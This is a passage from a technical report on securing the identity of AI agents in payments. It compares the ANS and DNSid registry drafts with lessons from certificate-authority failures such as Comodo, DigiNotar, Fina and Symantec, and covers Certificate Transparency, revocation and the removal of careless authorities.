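| ANS: revocation | When the RA acts | Up to 5 minutes until the private CA's revocation data shows it |
| DNSid: status page | When the responsible owner reports the agent as retired or revoked | No limit if the firm closed without doing so |
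| DNSid: maximum key age | When the agent's key becomes too old | 24 hours to 90 days, or no limit if the owner set none |
| DNSid: fresh signature from the agent's key | Whenever a client demands one | None |

The thief can get around several of these. Monitors should notice when the haulier's DNS records disappear, although they may at first mistake their absence for a network fault. The old records and the agent's description are public, though, so the thief can publish exact copies and pass the comparison. Monitoring the registered holder is more promising, but many registrars show only the name of a privacy service, which may be the same before and after the sale.

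The rule on a change of provider works only if the thief registers with ANS while the haulier's registration is still active. A thief who never registers can obtain a new certificate from a public CA and publish its fingerprint in signed DNS records, which satisfies Bronze and Silver clients. A Gold client rejects the agent because the log still contains the fingerprint of the haulier's certificate. After 5 October, the haulier's registration has expired, so the thief can register without a conflict and pass the Gold check too.

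The log would still record the change of provider, but a reputation service would have to act on it. Courtney and colleagues let scores follow a domain across versions, so a service that checks only the domain would give the thief the haulier's score.

*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) ties the history to keys as well as the name. The responsible owner and the agent both sign the log's first entry, which contains a public key for each. Later, only the agent's current key can authorise its replacement. The thief has neither private key, so cannot extend the haulier's history. A new DNSid identity would start with an empty record, and an investigator could still show who was responsible for the agent in May. The same rule hurts an honest company that buys the haulier's business, because the draft has no way to transfer responsibility while keeping the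 history.

A thief who takes over a firm's domain can pass every verification step that the DNSid draft lists for a live agent if the firm never recorded the agent's retirement. The thief can republish the old DNS record and put the old public keys back at the same web addresses. The connection passes the certificate check because the thief now controls the domain. If the status page is also on the domain, the thief can make it show the agent as active.

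The thief still cannot sign a new message with the agent's old private key. Ihsanullah uses that key for such signatures but leaves the exchange to other protocols, so the client itself has to require a signature. A maximum key age also helps, because the old key will eventually need replacing and the thief cannot authorise a replacement.

A firm that closes down can prevent most of this by revoking its agents' registrations and recording their retirement while it still has the keys. It could also keep paying for the domain for a few years, which costs far less than one fraudulent booking. Reputation services cannot count on every failing firm to do this, so they should attach scores to a verified company or a continuous series of keys, and suspend a domain's score when its owner changes. A recent registration date is a useful warning sign, but some registrars auction expired names before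 deleting them, and a name sold that way keeps its original date.

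## How certificate authorities check applicants, and how they were compromised

The attackers in the Sea Turtle campaign got valid certificates because a certificate authority (CA) checks only who controls a domain at that moment. An attacker can also deceive the CA without changing the owner's records, or break into the CA and bypass the check. ANS uses the same check and adds its own authorities, so it could fail in the same ways.

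### From application to signature

Let's Encrypt and many other CAs automate their checks with a protocol called ACME, short for Automatic Certificate Management Environment. If the supplier wants a certificate for billing.supplier.example, the exchange has five steps:

1. The supplier's software opens an account with the CA and creates a key for signing its requests.
2. It asks for a certificate for the name, and the CA replies with a random value.
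3. The software publishes a response based on that value and the account's key, either in a file on the website or in a DNS record.
4. The CA looks up the domain, fetches the file or record and checks the response.
5. The software sends the website's public key, and the CA signs a certificate for it.

A certificate authority (CA) can check that an applicant controls a domain without any person taking part. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and browser makers, sets the rules for these checks. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* allow a CA to reuse a successful check for up to 200 days, a limit that will fall to 10 days in March 2029. Until then, a hijacker who passes the check once may be able to get more certificates for months after the owner regains control.

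In older checks, the CA emailed a random value to a contact address from public registration data, or to a guessed address such as admin@supplier.example. Anyone who could read that mailbox could approve the certificate. The Forum banned using contact addresses from registration data in July 2025, with a narrow exception for CAs that are also the domain's registrar. It will ban guessed addresses in March 2028.

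Let's Encrypt's *DNS-PERSIST-01* (2026) describes a newer method, in which a DNS record that stays in place authorises one ACME account. The supplier's renewal software no longer needs a password for editing DNS, a password that companies often copy to many machines. But the authorisation never expires unless the owner sets a limit, so anyone who steals the account's key can keep requesting certificates until someone notices.

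### Any authority, any name

Because browsers generally accept any listed CA's certificate for any domain, a thief can go to the most careless CA even if the supplier chooses the most careful one. If there are *n* CAs and each has an independent chance *p* of a serious failure in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose 150 CAs each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 14 per cent a year, and about 78 per cent over ten years. If 149 of them cut their risk to 0.01 per cent but the last has a risk of 5 per cent, the yearly chance of at least one failure is 6.4 per cent, and more than three-quarters of that comes from the one CA.

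These risk figures are invented, and real failures are not independent, because CAs share software and attract the same attackers. The formula also counts failures but does not measure their damage. Two failures in 2011 show how much that damage can vary.

### Comodo: a partner's account

Comodo, a large CA, let partner firms act as registration authorities (RAs), which approved applications for Comodo to sign. According to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), an attacker broke into a user account at one RA and used it to order nine certificates. They covered Google's main site; login or mail pages at Google, Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft; Mozilla's site for browser add-ons; and "global trustee", which is not a domain name. The attacker never reached Comodo's signing keys but did not need them, because Comodo's system signed whatever the RA's account approved.

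Comodo detected the certificates almost immediately through internal checks and revoked them. It could confirm only that the attacker had received one of the nine. Comodo blamed a state, citing Iranian IP addresses and the attacker's targeting of communication services rather than banks, but it called this evidence circumstantial.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, did not rely on revocation alone, because an attacker who controls a victim's connection can also block the browser's check that a certificate is still valid. *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) explains that Mozilla wrote the certificates' serial numbers into Firefox so that the browser would reject them, and released the update on 22 March, a week after the attack. Mozilla did not disclose the attack until then because it feared the attackers would block the update, but it later called this the wrong decision.

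Mozilla had few other options because Comodo had signed the certificates directly with a root, the top-level key that browsers trust. Blocking that root would have cut off many honest websites. Mozilla therefore asked Comodo to give each registration authority (RA) its own intermediate certificate, which sits below the root and can sign other certificates. A browser could then block one RA's certificates without affecting the rest.

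In 2017 the Forum barred CAs from delegating domain checks to outside firms, but a CA may still hire others to confirm an organisation's name and address.

### DigiNotar: six weeks of silence

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that also issued certificates for government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the break-in, which the security company Fox-IT investigated. The intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the CA servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. In one script, the intruder left the same signature that investigators had found after the Comodo attack.

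DigiNotar kept its CA servers in a physically well-protected room, but the intruder could reach them over the network. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) reports that one weak password gave access to all of them. The company had been paying an outside firm for regular security tests and audits.

A daily test was supposed to check DigiNotar's issued certificates against its office records, but it had stopped working. When it ran again on 19 July, it exposed 128 false certificates. DigiNotar found more over the next eight days, revoked 332 in all and believed it had contained the attack. On 28 July it learned that someone in Iran had checked the status of a false certificate, but it still gave no public warning.

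DigiNotar had missed a certificate for *.google.com, which covers Gmail and other Google services. From 4 August, attackers used this certificate to impersonate Google. Browsers at 298,140 IP addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran, checked the certificate's status with DigiNotar. This is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since people can share an address or use more than one. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attackers most likely redirected people through DNS cache poisoning. Without the false certificate, browsers would have warned these users that they had not reached Google.

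On 28 August, a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum about a warning that the Chrome browser had displayed. Google had built an extra check into Chrome for its own websites, so Chrome rejected a certificate that other browsers would have accepted. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 41 days after discovering the break-in.

Fox-IT eventually counted 531 false certificates, including some for Facebook, the CIA and the anonymity network Tor. The list may be incomplete, because the intruder had tampered with logs stored on the CA servers. The Google certificate's serial number did not appear in DigiNotar's records. Until 1 September, DigiNotar's status service returned "good" for any serial number it did not recognise, so browsers received that response when they checked an unrecorded certificate.

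Investigators found no proof that the intruder had issued false government certificates, but could not rule it out. On 3 September the Dutch state publicly withdrew its trust and put its own director in charge of DigiNotar's operations. IEEE Spectrum ran the headline *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Ministries, lawyers and notaries all relied on the company's certificates, so officials had to weigh the effects of revocation case by case. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September, but its government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, and the tax administration kept some others in use longer, with extra safeguards.

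### Deceiving the check from outside

An attacker can also deceive a CA without breaking into its systems. One way is to divert the request that the CA sends to the supplier's server. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which IP addresses they can reach, and operators have traditionally accepted these announcements largely on trust. If an attacker's network announces the supplier's addresses, some of the supplier's traffic goes to the attacker. If the CA's request is part of that traffic, the CA gets the expected response from the attacker's machine and issues a certificate.

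*Multi-Perspective Validation & Geoblocking FAQ* mentions a case in which attackers diverted internet routes to obtain a fraudulent certificate during an attack on Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service.

Attackers can also deceive a CA with false registration data. WHOIS is an old protocol for looking up who has registered a domain, and each domain ending has its own WHOIS server. The registry for .mobi had moved its server to a new address and let the old domain lapse in December 2023. Security researchers at watchTowr Labs bought the old domain for $20 and set up a server there on 30 August 2024 (*We Spent $20 To Achieve RCE*, 2024). Within six days it had received 2.5 million queries from more than 135,000 systems, including those of several CAs.

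The researchers then made their server return their own email address for every .mobi domain. In their test, the CA GlobalSign offered whois@watchtowr.com as an address that could approve a certificate for microsoft.mobi.

GlobalSign heard about the problem from a journalist, not from the researchers, and blocked new .mobi certificates within five hours. Bonjean (2024), in *GlobalSign*, reports that the company found no wrongly issued .mobi certificates. But its list of WHOIS servers was also out of date for other domain endings, and it revoked 264 certificates across 14 of those endings because it could no longer rely on the checks behind the certificates. GlobalSign had kept its own list partly to support new endings quickly, and had no process for updating it when a registry moved its server.

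Using the official list would not have fully solved the problem, because registries report their own servers and nobody makes sure the entries stay current. An agent registry that stores addresses for checking companies or domain owners will face the same maintenance problem.

### Checking from several places

Attackers who divert routes often capture traffic from only part of the internet, so a CA can guard against this by repeating the domain check from distant locations and comparing the results. Let's Encrypt did this before the Forum required it. In 2024 it began sending five requests for each check, one from its main data centre and four from elsewhere. To pass, the main request and a set number of the others had to receive the right response.

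CAs voted unanimously for the requirement in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024), and it took effect in phases from 15 March 2025. According to SwissSign, a Swiss CA, CAs had to use at least two remote locations from September 2025. The minimum rises to five on 15 December 2026, and DigiCert planned to use six from the start of that month. Locations must be at least 500 kilometres apart to count separately.

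Suppose a diverted route captures each location with a probability of one half, independently of the others. A CA that checks from one place is fooled half the time. If it uses a main location and five remote ones, and allows one remote location to disagree, the attacker must capture the main location and at least four of the others. The chance of that is

½ × (5 + 1)/2⁵ = 6/64, or about 9 per cent.

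The real figure depends on the attack, because nearby networks often share routes. Google reports that the method worked against real traffic diversions researchers carried out under ethical safeguards, but it cannot detect an attacker who captures the traffic from every location. It can also reject honest applicants, such as a supplier whose website blocks visitors from abroad.

### Naming the permitted authority

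A domain owner can also publish a DNS record called CAA, short for Certification Authority Authorization, that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for the domain. Since September 2017, all public CAs have had to check for this record and refuse an application if the record excludes them. If every CA complies, an attacker can't get a certificate for the domain by exploiting careless checks at a CA the owner hasn't authorized.

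But browsers ignore the record when they decide whether to accept a certificate. Only CAs check it, so it would not have stopped the intruder at DigiNotar, who could issue certificates without following the rules. An attacker who controls the domain's DNS can change the record. An attacker can also apply to the permitted CA from a different account, although from March 2027 CAs must honour an optional setting that limits issuance to a named account.

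| Attack | Do checks from several places stop it? | Does a CAA record stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Route diverted in part of the internet | Usually | Only at CAs the record excludes |
| Route diverted everywhere | No | Only at CAs the record excludes |
| False registration data | No, every location gets the same wrong address | Yes, if the permitted CA does not use such data |
| Stolen DNS account | No | No, the thief can edit the record |
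| Break-in at a partner (Comodo) | Only if the CA runs the check itself | Only if the CA looks up the record itself |
| Break-in at the CA (DigiNotar) | No | No |

Since March 2026, CAs have also had to verify DNSSEC signatures when they look up a CAA record or, with some exceptions for email methods, check a domain. This helps only the minority of domains that use DNSSEC.

### Agent registries with many authorities

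Courtney and colleagues want ANS to become an open market in which any organisation can run an RA. Each RA would obtain its agents' identity certificates from a private CA, and clients would download a bundle containing the root certificates of all "compliant" RAs.

This would recreate the weakest-authority problem for incoming calls. Suppose an agent contacts the supplier's billing agent and presents an identity certificate for the buyer's payment agent. If the billing agent's software accepts any root in the bundle for any name, an attacker can impersonate the buyer by breaking into the least careful RA or private CA. If each of 20 authorities has an illustrative 1 per cent risk of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails that year is about 18 per cent, higher than for the 150 CAs in the earlier example.

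Outgoing calls are safer. The billing agent's public certificate comes from a CA that must follow the Forum's rules, so one dishonest RA could not by itself fool the payment agent.

ANS already has a partial remedy for incoming calls, since an operator can publish a fingerprint of its agent's identity certificate in DNS. If the billing agent compared the caller's certificate with that fingerprint, it would reject a false certificate from any RA, as long as the domain used DNSSEC and the attacker did not control its records. But the draft's connection steps do not include this comparison, which should be required for payments.

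The draft also reserves a field for the RA's identifier in one of the agent's DNS records, for use in a future with many RAs. The field could work like a CAA record. Browsers do not check CAA records, but agents' software could check this field and reject a certificate from any RA other than the one named. This record would also have to be signed.

### Who checks the checkers

The Forum's rules for public CAs do not cover ANS's private CAs, because browsers do not distribute the private CAs' roots. The draft also does not require RAs to check domains from several places. If the private CA relies on the RA's check, as Comodo did, an attacker who diverts a route or steals an RA account could obtain a false identity certificate.

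Public CAs have to publish their practices, update them every year and undergo audits. Browser makers can enforce these duties by refusing to trust a CA that ignores them. For ANS, whoever maintains the bundle of root certificates would have the same power. Courtney and colleagues propose a standards body modelled on the Forum, but leave its rules, dispute handling and root certificate management for later. The monitors in their design do not inspect an RA's network, where a flaw like DigiNotar's weak password would be.

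Audits can miss serious weaknesses, as happened at DigiNotar, so it is also worth limiting what each authority can do if it fails. The certificate format allows a root to restrict an intermediate certificate to certain domains, and software that enforces the restriction rejects certificates the intermediate signs for any other domain. If DigiNotar had been able to certify only names ending in .nl, the false certificate for Google's .com domain would not have worked, though Dutch government sites would still have been at risk.

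Browsers cannot easily apply such limits to every CA, because most CAs serve customers under many domain endings. Giving each ending to a single CA would also leave customers with no choice of CA.

Some agent registries would be easier to restrict. A company that runs an RA for its own agents only needs to certify names under its own domains, as does a platform that hosts customers' agents under its domain. The Forum already limits companies that approve their own certificate requests to their own domains. ANS names end in the agent's domain, so the same restriction could work for identity certificates. An attacker who broke into the buyer's own RA could then produce false names for the buyer's agents but not for the supplier's.

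A public RA such as GoDaddy's serves customers with unrelated domains, so a short fixed list would not work. For these RAs, the domain owner's choice in DNS is a more practical limit. This limit is weakest when the same company also manages the customer's DNS, because an intruder with access to both systems could change the owner's choice and then issue the false certificate. Separate logins for the two systems would help, as would the ANS draft's existing rule that the RA's software cannot edit certificate fingerprints.

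## Public logs, revocation and the removal of failed authorities

Better checks and narrower powers reduce the number of false certificates, but CAs will still issue some. Domain owners can find them in public logs, the CA can revoke them, and browser makers can stop trusting a CA that keeps making mistakes. All of this happens after the mistake, so the damage depends on how soon someone notices and how soon that information reaches the software that checks certificates.

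### How a log proves what it contains

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs in which CAs record the certificates they issue. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) traces it to the DigiNotar break-in. Several independent organisations run logs, and anyone can search them for certificates that cover a particular domain. A CA that submits a certificate receives a signed timestamp, in which the log operator promises to include that certificate. Many browsers reject a certificate that lacks timestamps from at least two logs.

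Downloading a whole log to check one certificate would be impractical, so logs use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. Suppose a log has eight entries. Its software hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, until only one hash, the root, remains:

```
                    root
             /                \
         h1234                h5678
        /     \              /     \
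      h12     h34          h56     h78
     /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4       h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries. Changing any entry changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends the client three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The client already has the certificate and can do the rest:

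1. It hashes the certificate to get h3.
2. It computes h34 = H(h3, h4).
3. It computes h1234 = H(h12, h34).
4. It computes H(h1234, h5678) and compares the result with the signed root.

A log operator can prove that an entry is in the log by supplying a short list of hashes, called an inclusion proof. With SHA-256, each hash takes 32 bytes, so a proof with three hashes takes 96 bytes. A log with *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up, so doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. A million entries need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a billion need 30, or 960 bytes. The log in the Agent Name Service (ANS) works the same way.

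A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose a client saved the root, H(h1234, h56), when the log had six entries. The log now has eight, and the operator sends h1234, h56 and h78. The client hashes the first two to recompute the old root, then computes H(h1234, H(h56, h78)) to get the new root. If both match the roots the operator signed, the first six entries have not changed. An operator who had replaced entry 2 would have a different h1234 and could not produce both roots.

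Neither proof stops an operator who keeps two trees. Suppose entry 8 is a false certificate for billing.supplier.example. The operator could show the payment agent a tree that contains it and show the supplier a tree with a harmless certificate in its place. Each tree grows consistently and passes every proof. The payment agent and the supplier can detect this only by comparing signed roots. Two different signed roots for a log of eight entries prove that the operator cheated. Requiring timestamps from two logs makes the deception harder, since both operators would have to hide the certificate.

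ANS would publish summaries of its log on a distributed ledger, where everyone would see the same root. This could expose a log operator who showed two clients different trees. But the high-assurance verification steps that Courtney and colleagues list do not include checking the ledger. A client that followed only those steps would accept a signed root from either tree, so payment software should also compare the root with the ledger.

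Google (2026) plans to build logging into certificates themselves by using "Merkle tree certificates". Each one contains an inclusion proof, so a CA cannot issue a working certificate without logging it. Google intends to begin a phase of issuing these certificates publicly in early 2027, with the help of established log operators. It plans to settle the requirements for further CAs early in that phase, before a third phase begins in the third quarter.

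### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the IP address of Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, which millions of devices use. An attacker with one of the certificates and its private key, who could also intercept a device's encrypted DNS queries, could have forged the answers if the device trusted Fina. Microsoft's list of trusted CAs included Fina, but those of Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not.

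Fina told Cloudflare that it had been testing its systems, had entered the wrong IP address and had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not verify this but found no evidence of misuse. The certificates also listed domain names such as test11.hr, most of them unregistered, so Fina cannot have checked them properly.

All twelve certificates were in the public logs. Fina had revoked nine of them by July 2025, some within minutes of issuing them, but the other three were still valid in September, one more than three months after it was issued. The first public report appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, over 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two direct reports before a message to a mailing list reached the right team on 3 September. Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the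 next morning.

Cloudflare runs a log and a service that alerts customers to new certificates for their domains, but the service did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Cloudflare had also not turned on alerts for all its own domains, because they produced more messages than its staff could review. The discovery was also partly luck. Most DNS programs do not require log timestamps, so they would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had never logged them.

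ANS has a similar gap for incoming calls, because the billing agent checks a caller's identity certificate against the private CA but not against the log. If that CA issued a false certificate without logging it, a company watching the log would not see it. The billing agent could close this gap by requiring every caller to prove that its certificate is in the log.

Companies that watch the ANS log will also face Cloudflare's problem of too many alerts, because every new version of an agent creates an entry. A supplier with 200 agents that each change weekly would produce 10,400 entries a year. Nobody will read them all, but the supplier's release software can check them against the versions it registered and raise an alert about any others. If each RA uses its own log, as Courtney and colleagues allow, the supplier will have to watch all the logs, including those of RAs it has never used.

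### Why browsers ignored failed checks

A domain owner who finds a false certificate can ask the CA to revoke it, but browsers then need a way to learn that it has been revoked. CAs traditionally offered a list of revoked certificates for browsers to download, or an online service that reported the status of individual certificates using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) counts about 3,000 revocation lists totaling 300 MB, which a browser would need to keep downloading to stay up to date. An OCSP response is small but delays the connection by a median of 100 milliseconds in Firefox. Each request also reveals to the CA which website the user is about to visit. Since browsers usually sent these requests unencrypted, anyone along the route could read them too.

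A browser also needs a rule for when a revocation check gets no answer. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* calls treating the certificate as invalid "hard fail" and treating it as valid "soft fail". With hard fail, an outage at one CA's OCSP service would cut users off from all of that CA's customers. Browsers generally chose soft fail. ImperialViolet (2012), a blog on browser security, compared soft fail to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because an attacker who can redirect someone to a fake website can usually block the revocation check as well.

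Soft fail can still work if the attacker is near the real website's server rather than the user. The blog acknowledged this, but pointed out that such an attacker can pass many CAs' domain checks and get a new certificate each time the owner has one revoked.

In 2025, certificate authorities began phasing out online revocation checks. Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August, mainly for privacy reasons. Aas (2025) explains in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that a government could force a CA to record which IP addresses asked about which websites. The service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Google Trust Services postponed its own OCSP shutdown to May 2026 because some customers needed more time (*October 2025*, 2025).

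Firefox now downloads a compressed list of all revoked certificates that appear in the public logs. Downloading it takes about 300 kB a day, and the list updates every 12 hours. Firefox checks certificates against its own copy, so the check reveals nothing about the user's browsing, and an attacker can no longer defeat it by blocking the connection to the CA. According to Mozilla, Chrome's daily list was twice as large but covered only about 35,000 certificates, which Google had picked by hand from the four million revoked. Mozilla considers partial lists unsafe because about half of all revocations give no reason, so nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones.

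### Letting certificates expire sooner

Even a complete revocation list includes only certificates that someone has found and revoked, but every certificate eventually expires without anyone having to act. In April 2025, CAs and browser makers agreed to cut the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 47. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 CAs in favour, none against and five abstentions, with Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also in favour. According to Richard Hicks' *47 day certificates*, the limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

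The CAs agreed partly because of earlier pressure. According to *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty Seven Days* (Ristić, 2025), CAs refused to shorten certificate lifetimes voluntarily in 2020, and Apple then imposed the 398-day limit on its own. CAs had to comply because their customers needed certificates that worked on Apple's devices.

Suppose a thief steals a website's private key at a random moment in the life of its certificate, and nobody notices. If the certificate lasts *L* days and the theft happens on day *t*, the thief can use the key for *L* − *t* more days. The average is *L*/2, which is 199 days for a 398-day certificate and 23.5 days for a 47-day one.

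This calculation assumes that the owner uses each certificate until its last day. Most renewal software replaces a certificate earlier, but the old one remains valid until it expires. If the owner switches to a new key and certificate after two-thirds of the old certificate's life, a theft of the old key happens on average *L*/3 days into that life, which leaves the thief 2*L*/3 days. That is 265 days for the longer certificate and 31 for the shorter one. An attacker who tricks a CA into issuing a new certificate can use it for its full life, which is up to 47 days even under the 2029 rule.

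Shorter certificate lifetimes therefore cut the average exposure by 88 per cent, but a thief needs only minutes to redirect a $50,000 payment. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* describes optional six-day certificates, which would reduce the simple average to three days. With certificates that short, a website goes offline within days if its renewal software breaks and nobody fixes it.

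### When an agent loses its registration

Suppose the supplier discovers at noon that someone has stolen its billing agent's keys, and asks the RA to revoke the agent's ANS registration. Other agents may keep trusting the thief for very different lengths of time, depending on what they check.

| What another agent relies on | How long it may still accept the thief |
|---|---|
| The identity certificate, when the thief calls other agents | Up to 5 minutes until the private CA's data shows the revocation, plus however long the other agent stores that data |
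| The certificate fingerprint in DNS | Up to an hour after the supplier deletes it, with the draft's example settings |
| The public certificate | Until the public CA revokes it and the other agent finds out, or until it expires |
| A stored log receipt | No limit |
| A stored agent card | No limit in the draft |

The five-minute target applies only to identity certificates. The payment agent, as the caller, checks the billing agent's public certificate, so it gets no benefit from the target. An agent that receives calls benefits only if it fetches the private CA's data often. If it fetched the data every 12 hours, as Firefox does with its list, it could keep accepting a revoked caller for about six hours on average.

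A log receipt proves that an agent's registration once entered the log, but it still passes verification after the registration is revoked. An operator can attach the receipt to the agent's signed card so that clients can verify the registration without contacting the log, but they still have to query the log to learn the agent's current status. If the log is unreachable, the draft falls back to weaker checks. This is soft fail again, and it gives a thief with a revoked agent's keys a reason to block access to the log.

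A payment agent that waits for the log would lose little time. The draft sets no uptime target for the log, but if the log met the RA's 99.9 per cent target, it would be unavailable for about nine hours a year. Even if those hours came in a single outage, the agent could wait and still pay an invoice due in 30 days, although people would not wait that long for a web page.

A client could also keep its own list of revoked agents, as Firefox does for website certificates. ANS publishes signed log events, including revocations, in a stream that other services can follow. Whoever controls the stream cannot forge events but can withhold them, so the client should refuse to pay when its latest signed summary of the log is too old. The list's size should not be a problem, since Firefox fits four million revocations into a few megabytes.

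A stored agent card can cause trouble even if nobody has stolen a key, because it may contain an address that the supplier has given up and another customer of the same platform now uses. The payment agent should download a fresh card before each large payment. It should also check the status of the supplier's agent in the log, because the card comes from that agent's own server.

### Removing a careless authority

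Revocation deals with one certificate at a time. If a CA keeps issuing bad certificates, a browser maker can remove it from the list of CAs the browser trusts. The rules for this list are called a root programme. Under Google's programme, each CA's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it on the list.

Symantec was one of the largest CAs when Google began investigating it in January 2017. The inquiry started with 127 improperly validated certificates and had grown to cover at least 30,000 by March. Google found that Symantec had let at least four outside organisations trigger certificate issuance, had not supervised those organisations properly, and had been slow to disclose the problems.

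Google decided against removing Symantec at once. Symantec had issued more than 30 per cent of the certificates valid in January 2015, and Firefox's usage data attributed 42 per cent of certificate checks to it, although Google thought that figure overstated the likely disruption. Users who see warnings on many honest websites learn to ignore them. If only one browser shows the warnings, users tend to blame the browser.

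Google first proposed to shorten the accepted age of Symantec's certificates with each new version of Chrome. The final plan, in Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), gave Symantec time to move customers to systems run by another company. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome 65 rejected certificates that Symantec's old systems had issued after 1 December 2017, Chrome 66 rejected those issued before June 2016, and Chrome 70 rejected the rest. The last step began in October 2018, 21 months after the investigation began.

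Many website owners still weren't ready. In July 2018, 3.5 per cent of the million most popular websites used certificates that browsers were about to reject, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. The share remained well above 1 per cent that autumn, and Mozilla postponed the final step in rejecting the certificates by one version of Firefox. DigiCert, which had taken over Symantec's certificate business, was offering free replacements, but Mozilla's *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust* reports that many owners seemed unaware of the deadline or were waiting for it.

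Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve as reasons for removing Entrust. By then, Google had a gentler method of removal. Chrome would reject any Entrust certificate whose log timestamps were later than 11 November 2024, but keep accepting older ones until they expired. The date in the certificate itself would have been less reliable, because the CA writes it and could backdate it. DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust, lists cut-off dates later that month for Apple and Mozilla. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) replied on Entrust's behalf that the company was disappointed but understood what had led to the decision.

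With this method, the last old certificates expire one maximum certificate lifetime after the cut-off. For Entrust, that meant mid-December 2025 at the latest, but with 47-day certificates it would have been the end of December 2024. The method suits a careless CA better than a hacked one like DigiNotar, because false certificates issued before the cut-off also keep working until they expire, unless someone finds them.

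Google took the same approach in 2025 with Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. It announced in a second notice titled *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Chrome would reject certificates from either company with log timestamps after 31 July. Chunghwa told DIGITIMES that it had missed policy deadlines but had not leaked any keys.

A large CA remains harder to remove because more customers must find a new one and other CAs must take them on. During the public discussion of Symantec, one website owner complained that Google was hurting innocent customers to punish a company. Another participant replied that nobody could safely trust any certificate from an unreliable CA. Distrusting only certificates issued after a cut-off date spares customers a sudden failure, and the CA may survive too. Cloudflare reports that Entrust arranged to keep supplying trusted certificates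 through another CA, SSL.com.

Browser makers can also pressure a large CA without removing it. From September 2027, Chrome will accept only two active website roots from each CA. DigiCert scheduled its move to two roots for November 2026, ten months before the limit takes effect.

### Who would do this for agents

A removal from Chrome affects only Chrome. A payment agent normally connects through a programming library that uses a list of CAs stored on the agent's machine. If that list still includes Entrust, the agent will accept Entrust certificates that Chrome rejects, unless the library's maker or the agent's operator has added a rule like Chrome's. The Fina case shows how much these lists can differ, even among large companies.

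Browser makers are also withdrawing support for public certificates that programs use to identify themselves when they call a server, a function that agents need. According to Ristić's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*, Google decided in February 2025 that CAs must stop using the roots in Chrome's list for this purpose. Let's Encrypt planned to issue its last certificates of this kind in July 2026. Agents that identify themselves by certificate will increasingly rely on private CAs, like those in ANS, which no browser maker supervises.

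Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, propose a central "Agent Root" that keeps a list of trusted registries. If a registry turns malicious or attackers take it over, the root announces that registry's removal. Search services called resolvers then stop returning the registry's agents. Their prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations a second, but they did not measure how quickly a removal reaches the resolvers. They also do not specify who would run the root, though most of them work at CNNIC, the organisation that runs China's .cn domain.

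Their naming scheme would also make a large registry very hard to remove. An agent from abc.com that registers with the registry atiagent.cn becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. If the root removes atiagent.cn, every agent registered there needs a new name. Partners would have to update their records, and reputation services would have to link the old name to the new one. An ANS name contains only the agent's own domain, so the agent could register with another RA and keep its name, much as Entrust's customers could keep their domains.

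Several kinds of company could take on the browser makers' role. Model providers are few and influential, and some run tools that connect to outside services for their customers. Those providers could block these tools from connecting to agents from a removed registry. But usually the application around the model makes the connection, so the provider never sees the other agent's certificate. Providers also have no control over models that people download and run on their own machines.

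Cloud platforms are closer to the connection, and one platform can host the agents of many operators. A platform that supplies the software for its customers' agents could check certificates for all of them. A platform that only rents out machines would have to filter network traffic. It may not see which agent a customer is contacting, because ANS supports encrypting the name at the start of a connection. Neither kind of platform covers agents that run in a company's own offices or on a phone.

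The makers of agent frameworks and software kits are the closest equivalent to browser makers, since their code can check a certificate and reject it. The ANS kit already installs the list of trusted private CAs. But browsers update themselves within days or weeks, while companies often keep server software on one version for months to avoid breaking it. An operator can also change open-source code or switch to a kit with looser rules. Apple could impose its limit in 2020 because CAs' customers needed to reach Apple's users, and no agent kit has comparable market power yet.

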